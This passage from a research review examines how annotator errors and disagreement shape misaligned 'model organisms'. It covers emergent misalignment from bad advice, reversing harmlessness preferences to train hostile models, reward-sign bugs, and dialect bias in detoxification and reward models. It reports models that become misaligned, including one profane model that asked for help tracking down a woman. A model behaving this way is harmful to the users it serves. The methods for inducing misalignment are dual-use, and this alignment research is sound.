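In the bad career advice that Paulo and colleagues studied, some examples affected misalignment much more than others, so the assumption behind counting wrong labels, that examples matter about equally, doesn't hold there. They divided the examples into ten equal groups by estimated influence on misalignment and trained a separate model on each. Training on the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower.

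Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, made the model slightly more misaligned than training on all of it. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% the researchers chose. A single pass through 1% of the data had little effect. Repeating the most influential 1% until training was as long as usual produced most of the full effect, while repeating the least influential 1% equally often produced hardly any. If annotators wrongly removed 50 examples from such a dataset, the result would depend on which 50 they removed.

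In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues also found that a small part of a dataset can produce most of the effect of training on all of it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a public collection of conversations, and its instruction-following score rose from 38% to 67%, while harmful answers increased by about 2%. Training on only the 5% of conversations they rated safest made the model equally good at following instructions, with a much smaller increase in harmful answers.

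A classifier can label harmful examples accurately without identifying the ones that most affect the model. Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice, then compared the safety classifier WildGuard with their influence estimate as ways to choose which examples to remove. WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly. The influence estimate made more mistakes but was at least as good at changing how misaligned the model became. When a language model rated the bad advice on qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and potential for harm, the influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the link was only moderate.

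In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, which gave it a misalignment rate of 18.7%. They then used several methods to remove half of the data and retrained. A method based on internal activity left 1,942 pieces of bad advice in the data, and the rate fell to 6.1%. A method based on estimated influence left fewer, 1,751, but the rate fell only to 12.2%. An LLM judge that read each text left just 163, and the misalignment disappeared. Accurate labels clearly help when the harmful texts are easy to recognise.

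Their main experiment had a very different result, which supports the second view. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 varied examples and tried to remove habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the texts contained such wording, yet removing the 10% that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the habit. For most habits, removing the texts that seemed most responsible made no more difference than removing texts at random. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned a general assistant character and that almost any fine-tuning brought it out, even training on programming problems alone.

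Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples that seemed most responsible for it reduced it, and training on programming alone didn't produce it. This fits Goodfire's finding that particular preference pairs taught OLMo 2 when to comply with harmful requests. Wrong labels may therefore matter more for an organism meant to answer dangerous questions than for one meant to have an unpleasant manner, although neither experiment compared the two directly.

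Paulo and colleagues also compared which training examples most influence different models. Two rankings of influence for the same model, estimated from different random starting points, had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Removing the examples that mattered most to another model usually changed misalignment less than removing those that mattered most to the model being trained. The same wrong labels could therefore have little effect on one organism and a noticeable effect on another trained on the same data.

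## Whose judgement is learned when annotators disagree

Annotators may label a text differently because one of them made a mistake or they hold different views. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which crowdworkers chose the better of two chatbot answers, contains both kinds of case. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a mistake. A user who liked the idea of board games on a date asked for other suggestions, and the worker chose an answer that offered to invent a board game over one that suggested dancing, hiking or cooking together. Another user wanted more places to visit in San Diego. One answer recommended Legoland and the zoo, the other shopping and craft beer, and a reasonable person could prefer either. The dataset records both choices in the same way.

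Whether a disagreement counts as an error also depends on the instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish "descriptive" instructions, which ask for the annotator's own view, from "prescriptive" ones, which give everyone a rule to apply. If two annotators disagree under a rule, one of them misapplied it or the rule is unclear. If they gave their own views, both labels may be right, and the labels alone can't show whether one is a mistake.

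To compare the two approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had them judge the same 200 tweets from the 2017 keyword dataset. The group that gave personal views on whether each tweet was hateful agreed 73.90% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.20. The group with detailed guidelines agreed 93.72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group, which got only a short definition of hate speech, agreed no more than the first (72.50%, with a kappa of 0.15), apparently because people without detailed guidance fell back on their own opinions.

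Detailed guidelines let the builder of a model organism state which definition of harm went into the training data. They don't make the definition right, and they can't cover every text, so annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose five annotators label five posts in AAE. Annotators 4 and 5 speak the dialect and judge every post correctly, while the other three don't speak it.

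| Post | Annotators 1, 2 and 3 | Annotators 4 and 5 | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly teasing | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |
| Greeting with a swear word | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |
| Insult in unfamiliar slang | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless |
| Open threat | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Remark about the weather | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

The majority label is wrong for three of the five posts. An organism trained on the posts labelled harmful would learn from the teasing, the greeting and the threat, but not the insult.

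Makers of safety datasets check their majority labels. For the test portion of WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and chatbot answers labelled for harm, *WildGuard* (2024) describes taking a majority vote, dropping items on which no two annotators agreed, and manually inspecting items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the chosen label. These checks should catch careless labels, but they would miss the teasing in the table if GPT-4 misread it the same way the majority did.

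Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for views that voting removes in 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Most demographic groups objected to some conversations that the overall majority considered safe. For example, raters with a college education considered it unsafe for a chatbot to suggest tea for a cough, which they may have regarded as medical advice, while raters with less education did not. Neither view is plainly mistaken, but a single label can record only one of them.

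Some of the disagreement arose because raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's replies, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user was abusive, even when the chatbot had replied well. If most annotators of a dataset made this mistake, its "unsafe" answers would include polite refusals, and a model organism fine-tuned on those answers would be trained partly on good behaviour.

### How much annotators disagree about safety

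In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label a chatbot's answers to provocative questions as safe or unsafe. Yeh and colleagues relabelled a sample of the Anthropic dataset. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix. Oesterling and colleagues compared language models that labelled some of the BeaverTails answers. The studies measured different things, so their results can't be ranked against each other.

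| Dataset | Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Crowdworkers with one another | 99,734 questions with answers | 81.68% agreement on the safety label |
| Anthropic preferences | Three researchers' majority with the original choice | 160 pairs of answers | 25% reversed |
| WildGuardMix | Six students with the original label | 1,275 difficult prompts | 27.5% changed |
| BeaverTails | Five language models with one another | Answers about drugs and weapons | 10% to 20% conflicting labels for each pair of models |

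Under the BeaverTails rules, an answer was safe only if, taken together with its question, it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. Each answer got 3.34 labels on average. Workers also ranked answers to the same question by harmlessness, but agreed only 60.91% of the time, when chance would give 50%. If these agreement rates are averages over pairs of workers, kappa is roughly 0.63 for the safety label and 0.22 for the ranking. The rules already placed every safe answer above every unsafe one, so much of the disagreement was probably about how to rank two unsafe answers or two safe ones. A researcher who trains an organism on the unsafe answers would therefore have more consistent data than one who uses the rankings for preference training.

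Yeh and colleagues drew 80 pairs from the helpfulness half of the Anthropic dataset and 80 from the harmlessness half. Three members of their laboratory judged each pair, and could also mark both responses as good or both as bad. The majority reversed the original choice in a quarter of the pairs and called both responses bad in another quarter. With only 160 pairs, each share could easily be off by 7 percentage points. The three relabellers also disagreed with each other (kappa of 0.46), so their majority verdict doesn't settle which original choices were wrong.

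Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs on which the relabellers disagreed and attributed only 2% to clear mistakes in the original labels. They attributed 28% to taste, 29% to people applying different criteria, and 37% to people applying the same criteria with different strictness. Most of the apparent noise in these pairs is therefore difference of opinion. The breakdown doesn't cover the reversed pairs on which the relabellers agreed, where mistakes may be more common.

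The WildGuardMix figure is not an error rate for the whole dataset, because Ferrao and colleagues chose only prompts to which three classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 35% and 65%. Of these prompts, 70.1% were adversarial, meaning that they disguised what the user wanted. The students changed 15.2% of the chosen prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. On prompts that several students labelled, their agreement (kappa) was 0.55.

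Ferrao and colleagues then trained two classifiers on the same prompts, one with the old labels and one with the new. The new labels raised the average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct, from 0.800 to 0.811. Changing more than a quarter of the labels made little difference to a classifier, but it might matter more to an organism trained to imitate the harmful prompts.

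Models used as annotators also disagree. Oesterling and colleagues compared five models from only two families, GPT-4o and Qwen, and found disagreement even within a family. A researcher who used one of these models to select harmful texts about drugs and weapons would get different labels for 10% to 20% of the texts by choosing another. Oesterling and colleagues also estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled BeaverTails, apparently referring to its smaller version of about 30,000 answers. This is a rough guess, because it applies the models' disagreement about drugs and weapons to human judgements of every kind of harm.

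### Pooled preferences and the Borda count

Preference data don't need a majority vote, because the training itself can combine conflicting choices. A common way to train a reward model is to have it give each answer a score u, and to assume that annotators prefer answer a to answer b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if annotators have different preferences and the model isn't told who made each choice, the scores rank answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any answer any score.

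A researcher might build a hostile organism by reversing judgements of which answer is less harmful, so that the more harmful answer counts as better. Suppose a user complains to a chatbot, which could reply with a politely worded threat, an insult full of swearing or a sarcastic remark. Three of five annotators consider the threat the most harmful, then the insult, then the sarcasm. The other two read the threat as an expression of concern, so they consider the insult the most harmful, then the sarcasm, then the threat. The table shows the share of annotators who consider each row's answer more harmful than each column's.

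| | Threat | Insult | Sarcasm | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Insult | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Sarcasm | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority considers the threat worse than either alternative, but the insult has the highest Borda count. A reward model fitted to the swapped choices would predict that annotators prefer the insult to the threat 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. An organism trained to earn high scores would therefore learn to swear at users rather than threaten them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other head-to-head.

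The insult wins because everyone considers it worse than sarcasm. If the researcher had left the sarcastic answer out, the threat would have won by three votes to two. So what the organism learns can depend on which other answers the annotators saw. A majority vote on each pair before training would also favour the threat here, but in the example with five AAE posts, the majority misread the texts.

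Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer not to hear about grants for poorer students, who need the information badly. Training on everyone's choices would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average strength of people's preferences from comparisons alone. In the reversed data, an answer that terrifies a few readers could likewise lose to one that mildly annoys most of them.

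These problems don't arise if annotators' departures from the average view are random and follow the same distribution for every answer. Under mild conditions, training then ranks the answers by their average value, much as random label errors can leave a classifier's best decision unchanged. The theorem is also idealised, because a language model can produce a vast range of answers and annotators compare only a few. DPO fits the same kind of formula without a separate reward model, so it should have a similar tendency, though the original model also influences the result.

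Reversing the real Anthropic preferences would raise a further difficulty. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that the crowdworkers who compared answers for harmlessness got no definition of harm. The workers had to provoke harmful answers in their conversations, and some asked about violent crime while others asked what a person would write in alphabet soup. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers that workers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because they were useless, for example a string of symbols or a repetition of the question, and 43.7% were themselves harmful.

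If a researcher swapped these preferences, only about one pair in eight would train the model to prefer the originally rejected answer over a proper refusal. Most of the others would train it to prefer an objectionable answer over a useless one, or a very harmful answer over a less harmful one. The resulting organism might become more fluent and more extreme without becoming much more willing to answer harmful requests. This is a prediction from the contents of the data, since none of these studies trained such an organism.

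### Labels from the people a post is about

When annotators disagree about a post that mentions a group, one option is to trust the members of that group. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. The posts came from a collection of machine-written statements, and GPT-4o wrote surrounding comments for many of them. For each post, three members of the group it mentioned and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group.

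The two sets of annotators disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders called posts toxic that the group considered harmless more often than the reverse, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that the group saw. An organism trained on the outsiders' labels could therefore learn too much from harmless remarks about some groups and too little from real insults to others.

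Suvarna and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of labels and tested it as a classifier on 669 posts. Its accuracy rose from 64.3% before fine-tuning to 75.2% after training on the targeted groups' labels, 74.9% after training on the pooled labels and 72.3% after training on the outsiders' labels. The advantage over the pooled labels is about two posts, which could easily be chance. The advantage over the outsiders' labels, about 19 posts, is more convincing, but the test counted the targeted groups' labels as correct, which favours a model trained on labels of the same kind.

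The pooled labels may have done well because every post had as many raters from the group it was about as from outside it. Most datasets lack this balance. Members of a group also disagree with one another, so a few members can't settle what the whole group finds offensive. The posts were about the groups rather than written in their dialects, so the result may not hold for posts in AAE.

### Keeping each annotator's labels

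Röttger and colleagues list several ways to train classifiers without reducing annotators' judgements to one label. Researchers can model each annotator separately, group annotators with similar views, or train on the share of annotators who chose each label. Another method, jury learning, predicts how a panel with a chosen mix of people would judge a text.

A builder of model organisms could use the shares as weights. If a fraction wᵢ of annotators called text i harmful, supervised fine-tuning would minimise

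Σ wᵢ × (−log p(text i)),

so that a disputed text counts less than one to which everyone objected. For the five posts in AAE, the teasing and the greeting would each get a weight of 0.6, the slang insult 0.4 and the threat 1. Truly harmful posts would then make up 54% of the total weight, compared with a third of the posts under majority vote. This is an improvement, but the misread posts still count for more than the insult. Keeping only unanimous labels would remove the false alarms, at the cost of leaving the threat as the only example. Trusting the two AAE speakers would give the right training set, but the builder has to know who they are.

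Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, to show how much judgements of that answer might differ. They tested it on the Anthropic dataset, where some workers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method detected that the choices followed two standards, although the researchers had not given it this information.

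They also made a reward model more cautious by judging each answer on a score near the bottom of its range. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The best cautious version did so for 13.4%, but was 2 percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. A builder could do the same with harmfulness scores, selecting answers that rate as harmful even near the bottom of their range, so that the organism learns from answers almost everyone objects to.

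Oesterling and colleagues instead fit a small, readable model to each annotator's labels. The model learns which of several hundred topics or features in a text lead that annotator to call it unsafe. To test the method, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one role and drugs as safe in another. The fitted models correctly showed that the first "annotator" objected to drugs and the second to weapons. Before training, a builder could use the method to find out whether a real annotator flags every mention of a weapon. Oesterling and colleagues also suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. That could make a safety filter more inclusive, but in an organism's training set it would add every text that any group dislikes, including any that a group has misread.

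A simpler precaution is to record the reason for each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators note which guideline they applied to each text. If a guideline later turned out to be poor, the builder could remove the texts labelled under it and retrain the organism without relabelling everything.

With separate labels, researchers could also test how disagreement affects an organism. Using BeaverTails, for instance, they could train one organism on answers that every worker marked unsafe and another on the same number of answers that the workers disagreed about. The disputed answers are probably milder, so a weaker result from the second organism wouldn't by itself show that disagreement matters. A fairer test would train both organisms only on disputed texts, one on those that one group of annotators called harmful and the other on those that a different group did.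 The two sets would be matched for size and severity.

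## Whether dialect and swearing are learned along with harm

Annotators often mark harmless posts as toxic because they contain swearing or are in African American English (AAE). The most direct way to test what a model organism learns from such posts would be to train one organism on the original labels and another on labels corrected by AAE speakers, then compare them. Researchers could also train a model only on AAE posts that annotators had marked as toxic. They do not appear to have published either experiment.

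*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) has the closest design, though it studies gender stereotypes in hiring. The researchers collected preferences between hiring recommendations and biased them by a controlled amount, q. At q = 0 they left the preferences unchanged, and 52% to 58% favoured the stereotypical recommendation. At q = 1 all of them did. The researchers trained reward models on 400 pairs at each level of q and used them to choose 2,000 answers for fine-tuning a language model. A study of dialect could let q be the share of harmless posts in African American English that are marked toxic. The hiring results can't replace that study, because a stereotype is part of a recommendation's content, whereas a dialect is a way of writing.

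### Steering away from a toxic model

Some of the indirect evidence comes from attempts around 2020 to detoxify language models such as GPT-2, which sometimes continued innocent prompts with abuse. Two of the methods used a model trained on toxic comments to steer another model away from abuse.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, fine-tuned a model with 345 million parameters on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, each with a code for its class. The model could then estimate how probable any text was as a toxic comment and as a non-toxic one. While the larger GPT-2 XL was writing, GeDi used Bayes' rule to calculate, for every possible next word, the probability that the text would be non-toxic. It then adjusted the larger model's choice:

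new P(word) ∝ P(word) × P(non-toxic | text so far, word)^ω,

where ω sets the strength of the steering. On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), human raters gave GPT-2 XL an average of 1.45 without steering and less than 1.2 with it.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate models. They trained the "anti-expert" on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and an "expert" on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. The steered probability is

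new P(word) ∝ P(word) × [P_expert(word) / P_anti-expert(word)]^α,

with α = 2 in their main experiment. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Without steering, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, according to Perspective API. With steering, the figure was about 13%. An anti-expert trained on only about 650 toxic comments still reduced toxicity substantially, so a few annotators could have decided what it learned.

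Both methods rely on a contrast, which cancels out whatever toxic and non-toxic comments have in common. Krause and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model on positive and negative film reviews and having it continue the openings of book chapters. When the model wrote by itself, raters thought 55% to 65% of its continuations resembled film reviews. When it only steered GPT-2 XL, the figure was 2% to 16%, compared with 3% for GPT-2 XL alone. Liu and colleagues also found that their models trained on film reviews tended to turn every text towards films.

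The builder of an organism uses the trained model by itself, with no contrast to cancel out the other things it learned. The labels on the film reviews recorded only whether a review was positive, yet the model also learned the film-review genre. An organism trained on toxic comments should also learn how the commenters write, including their swearing and dialect. The effect may be weaker for dialect, because every text in the earlier training data was a film review, but only some toxic comments are in African American English (AAE).

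### What detoxified models lost

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, including GeDi and further training on non-toxic comments. They then measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n word pieces it is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(piece | earlier pieces)),

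so a higher value means that the model finds the text less likely. The test texts were harmless tweets in AAE and versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English.

Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on white-aligned tweets. Increasing the strength of GeDi, a detoxification method, raised the ratio to almost 400. Another method, which adjusts the model's internal activity using a toxicity classifier, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues had removed disputed comments, which between 10% and 50% of annotators had marked as toxic, but this was not enough to prevent the bias.

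They also gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in AAE. Workers judged GeDi's continuation more relevant than GPT-2's half as often for AAE prompts as for white-aligned ones.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to a link between African American English (AAE) and the toxic label in the training data, and they think both annotators and sampling created that link. They did not repeat the training with corrected labels, so they can't say how much annotators and sampling each contributed. Some of the damage also came from training on website comments and testing on tweets, and AAE tweets may differ more from those comments than white-aligned tweets do.

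In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective API to remove toxic documents from a large collection of web pages, then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. Filtering made the models worse at predicting tweets in both dialects, but performance fell more for African American English (AAE). The unfiltered model was already worse at AAE, which made up 0.07% of the documents.

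The researchers also used tweets as prompts. With AAE prompts, Perspective API rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic 72% of the time for the unfiltered model and 22% for the strictly filtered one. With white-aligned prompts, the figures were 59% and 14%. Human raters found no such gap, giving the unfiltered model's continuations an average toxicity of 0.11 for AAE prompts and 0.10 for white-aligned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The filtered model's averages were 0.02 and 0.04. The raters judged only 100 samples of each kind, so small differences could be chance. Still, a researcher who relied on the automatic scores might have concluded that AAE prompts led to more abuse.

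A bias can also leave perplexity almost unchanged. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's outputs, it can raise the average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n. For a text of 100 tokens, a filter that rejected 99% of outputs would add less than 0.05. A model could therefore almost stop writing in a dialect while its measured loss hardly changed.

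### What the toxic model had learned

The GeDi result suggests that the steering model had learned to associate AAE with toxicity. GeDi lowers the probability of words that fit toxic comments better than harmless ones, so if it made AAE much less likely, the steering model must have treated AAE as more typical of toxic comments.

DExperts can strongly suppress AAE even if the toxic model, the anti-expert, would rarely write in it on its own, because a small difference between the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities is enough. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the anti-expert gives the AAE word "finna" (going to) a probability of 0.1%, and the expert gives it 0.05%. With α = 2, DExperts would multiply the word's weight by (0.05/0.1)², or a quarter, although the anti-expert would produce the word there only once in a thousand times.

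The other results are less informative, because filtering the training data and training further on harmless comments don't involve a toxic model. They show what a model loses when it trains on texts judged harmless. A model trained on the rejected texts might gain what that model lost, but neither group of researchers tested this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text by racial minorities, so they added human ratings. But they evaluated the steered text, not the anti-expert's own output, whose dialect remains unknown.

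### A reward with the wrong sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an accident in which a model that generated its own text did learn what annotators had objected to. The researchers were using human ratings to train language models for tasks such as continuing a text with positive sentiment. A programming mistake reversed the reward, so the model was rewarded most for text that people would have rated lowest. Reversing the reward alone would usually produce gibberish, but the mistake also reversed the penalty for departing from the original model's language, and the output remained coherent.

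The instructions required annotators to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the opening was.

This strongly supports the first view, at least for training toward an extreme score. The model learned the one kind of text that the instructions had singled out, rather than insults or threats. If the instructions had singled out swearing, the model would probably have learned to swear.

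It is harder to tell whether a model would learn dialect along with harm. Annotators who rate African American English (AAE) slightly lower than other English will still rate explicit text much lower, so a reversed reward would favour explicit text more strongly than AAE. But the two penalties could add up, and explicit text in AAE would then earn the highest reward. We can't tell from the accidental reversal whether this would happen, because nobody planned it as an experiment or varied the ratings.

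### Dialect in reward models

Whether a reversed reward would favour AAE depends on how reward models score it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used grammatical and spelling rules to translate the prompts and answers from standard English into AAE. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

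Some of the errors concerned safety. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly preferred a refusal. When the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the answers were in African American English (AAE), it preferred the answer that gave a PIN.

Every model also gave the AAE answers lower scores than the same answers in standard English, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, even when the prompt was in AAE. If a researcher reversed one of these reward models to build an organism, using AAE would increase the reward, and the organism might learn to use it together with harmful content.

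The result was much less clear for texts that people had written. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 AAE texts, mostly tweets, and their standard English versions. Six reward models significantly preferred standard English, nine preferred AAE and two showed no significant preference. This test was unnatural because the texts had no prompts, which reward models normally take as input. But the rule-based translations were also somewhat artificial, and AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of texts translated by some of the rules at only 3.01 out of 5. When scoring the translations, the reward models may have been penalising odd sentences as well as dialect.

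The cause is also uncertain. Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models are less accurate on AAE partly because preference datasets contain little of it. If so, a reward model could handle AAE badly even if no annotator had misjudged an AAE message.

### Why a learned dialect might stay hidden

An organism might learn to associate AAE with hostility and still write in standard English, because many chat models strongly favour standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters on 17,479 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into standard English. The researchers split each tweet and translation into an opening and a continuation. All six models assigned a higher probability to the standard continuation, even after an AAE opening. This may be partly because a language model wrote the translations, while people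 wrote the tweets.

The researchers also asked the models to choose the better continuation. The models generally preferred standard English. After an AAE opening, Phi-4 chose it 59.9% of the time. The two exceptions were Gemma-3, which chose AAE 63.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, which was close to 50%. On a separate set of 2,000 pairs, however, every model, including Gemma-3, chose AAE less than half the time.

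The researchers used these 2,000 pairs to test ways of making the models match the user's dialect. One was to fine-tune the models on continuations in the same dialect as the opening. Another was activation steering, in which they calculated the average difference in internal activity between AAE and standard English openings, then added it to the model's activity as it ran. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening.

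| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Fine-tuning the models to match the dialect raised the share by only 6 to 12 percentage points, while steering raised it by 18 to 24. The models evidently could favour AAE, but ordinary fine-tuning only partly brought this out. Three native speakers compared the steered and original continuations of 200 AAE openings. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the original one in 9.8%.

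An organism trained on toxic comments might therefore write little AAE in tests even if half its training data were in AAE. This is uncertain because the fine-tuned models had to match both dialects, while an organism would see AAE among its bad examples whatever the user's dialect was. Researchers could look for a hidden association by steering an organism towards AAE and checking whether it became more hostile than the original model did under the same steering.

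### Swearing without harm

Swearing seems easier to train into a model. The best evidence is a 2025 forum post, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, which examines whether changing only the style of harmless answers would make a model misaligned.

The author had a model answer requests for information about randomly chosen Wikipedia topics. Another model rewrote the answers with frequent swear words while keeping the facts and the helpful content. Two models then checked each rewritten answer for other problems, such as hostility towards the reader or insulting remarks about ethnic groups, and the author kept only those that both approved. About 2,000 remained, and the 30 checked by hand were satisfactory. The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the rewritten answers and another on the original polite ones, then asked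 both models the questions that Betley and colleagues had used to test for emergent misalignment.

On the first 200 answers, the LLM judge gave low alignment scores to answers that the author considered harmless but very profane. The author switched to another judge and added instructions that swearing was not misalignment if the underlying message was helpful and harmless. The scores improved, but some bias remained. For example, when a user felt bored, the model asked, with a great deal of swearing, what exactly was boring them, and the new judge gave this answer 0 out of 100. It also gave 0 to an answer in which the model wished for the complete FBI file on The Doors.

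The author then read the 75 answers with the lowest scores and found only 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 that were selfish but not malicious. The model trained on polite answers gave no malicious ones. In one low-scoring answer, the profane model asked for help tracking down a woman, whom it described in degrading sexual terms. Most of the others were merely rude or strange, and some proposed radical but apparently well-meant policies, such as a global minimum wage. The profane model had also become less coherent.

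The author concluded that the model had taken on the character of someone who swears a lot. Even its harmful answers were more like those of an unpleasant person than the cartoonishly evil ones given by models trained on insecure code. This fits the second view, since the training answers contained no bad advice and yet more than the model's vocabulary changed. It is also consistent with the prediction that an organism trained on the 2017 keyword dataset would become foul-mouthed rather than hateful. A judge that penalises swearing could give such an organism a high misalignment rate, although most of its answers would do little harm.

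The evidence is thin because it comes from one person's forum post about one small model. The author sorted the answers alone, apart from 10 that family members checked. The figure of 10 out of 75 doesn't estimate how often the model was malicious, because the 75 answers were the lowest-scoring ones. The author planned to repeat the experiment with AAE, which would have come closer to testing dialect directly.

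### Harmless but unusual training data

The few malicious answers may have come from training on unusual text rather than from swearing in particular. Chat models rarely swear, so the rewritten answers were unlike anything the model normally produced, and training on any such text may weaken its good behaviour. The comparison with polite encyclopaedic answers can't separate these two explanations.

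The experiments on harmless data in *Position* give a rough idea of how much misalignment unusual text can cause by itself. They used the same Llama model as the forum post. After training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, 5.88% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.52% after training on answers that involved excrement, although the second dataset had only 200 examples. The rates changed with a different judge. Gupta and colleagues caution that the results don't show whether the cause was weaker safety training, a general loss of ability or a change of character.

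If an organism trained on crude comments gave misaligned answers 5% of the time, its builders could not attribute this to the abuse in the data, because harmless data can produce a similar rate. They would need to compare it with a model trained on text that is just as unusual for a chatbot but contains no abuse. This comparison matters even more for AAE. Chat models seldom write in it, so training on friendly AAE might also produce a few misaligned answers. Unless researchers also trained a model on another unusual but harmless style, they could mistake the effect of unfamiliar text for a link between the dialect and bad behaviour, and so repeat the annotators' error.

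## Whether human-written data produce the same misbehaviour as synthetic data

Toxicity datasets contain comments written by people, while the best-known model organisms were trained on text written by language models. Domingues and colleagues compiled 49 datasets from research on emergent misalignment and related effects. The datasets cover subjects from insecure code to car maintenance, but none is a collection of labelled toxic comments. If harmful human text affects a model differently from synthetic text, an organism trained on toxic comments may not behave like the well-known ones, and findings about how those organisms respond to a mixture of good and bad examples may not apply to it.

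### Web documents about villains

Vetter and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They first trained four open models on synthetic advice about medicine, law and security, using 5,400 answers per subject. Harmful advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, while good advice on the same subjects produced at most 0.42%.

The researchers then looked for human text with similar content. They drew a million documents from a public collection of web pages and ranked them by how strongly each document activated persona features that could cause misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. For each of three models, the researchers chose one feature, took the 50,000 documents that activated it most, and had language models score and filter them until 1,000 remained.

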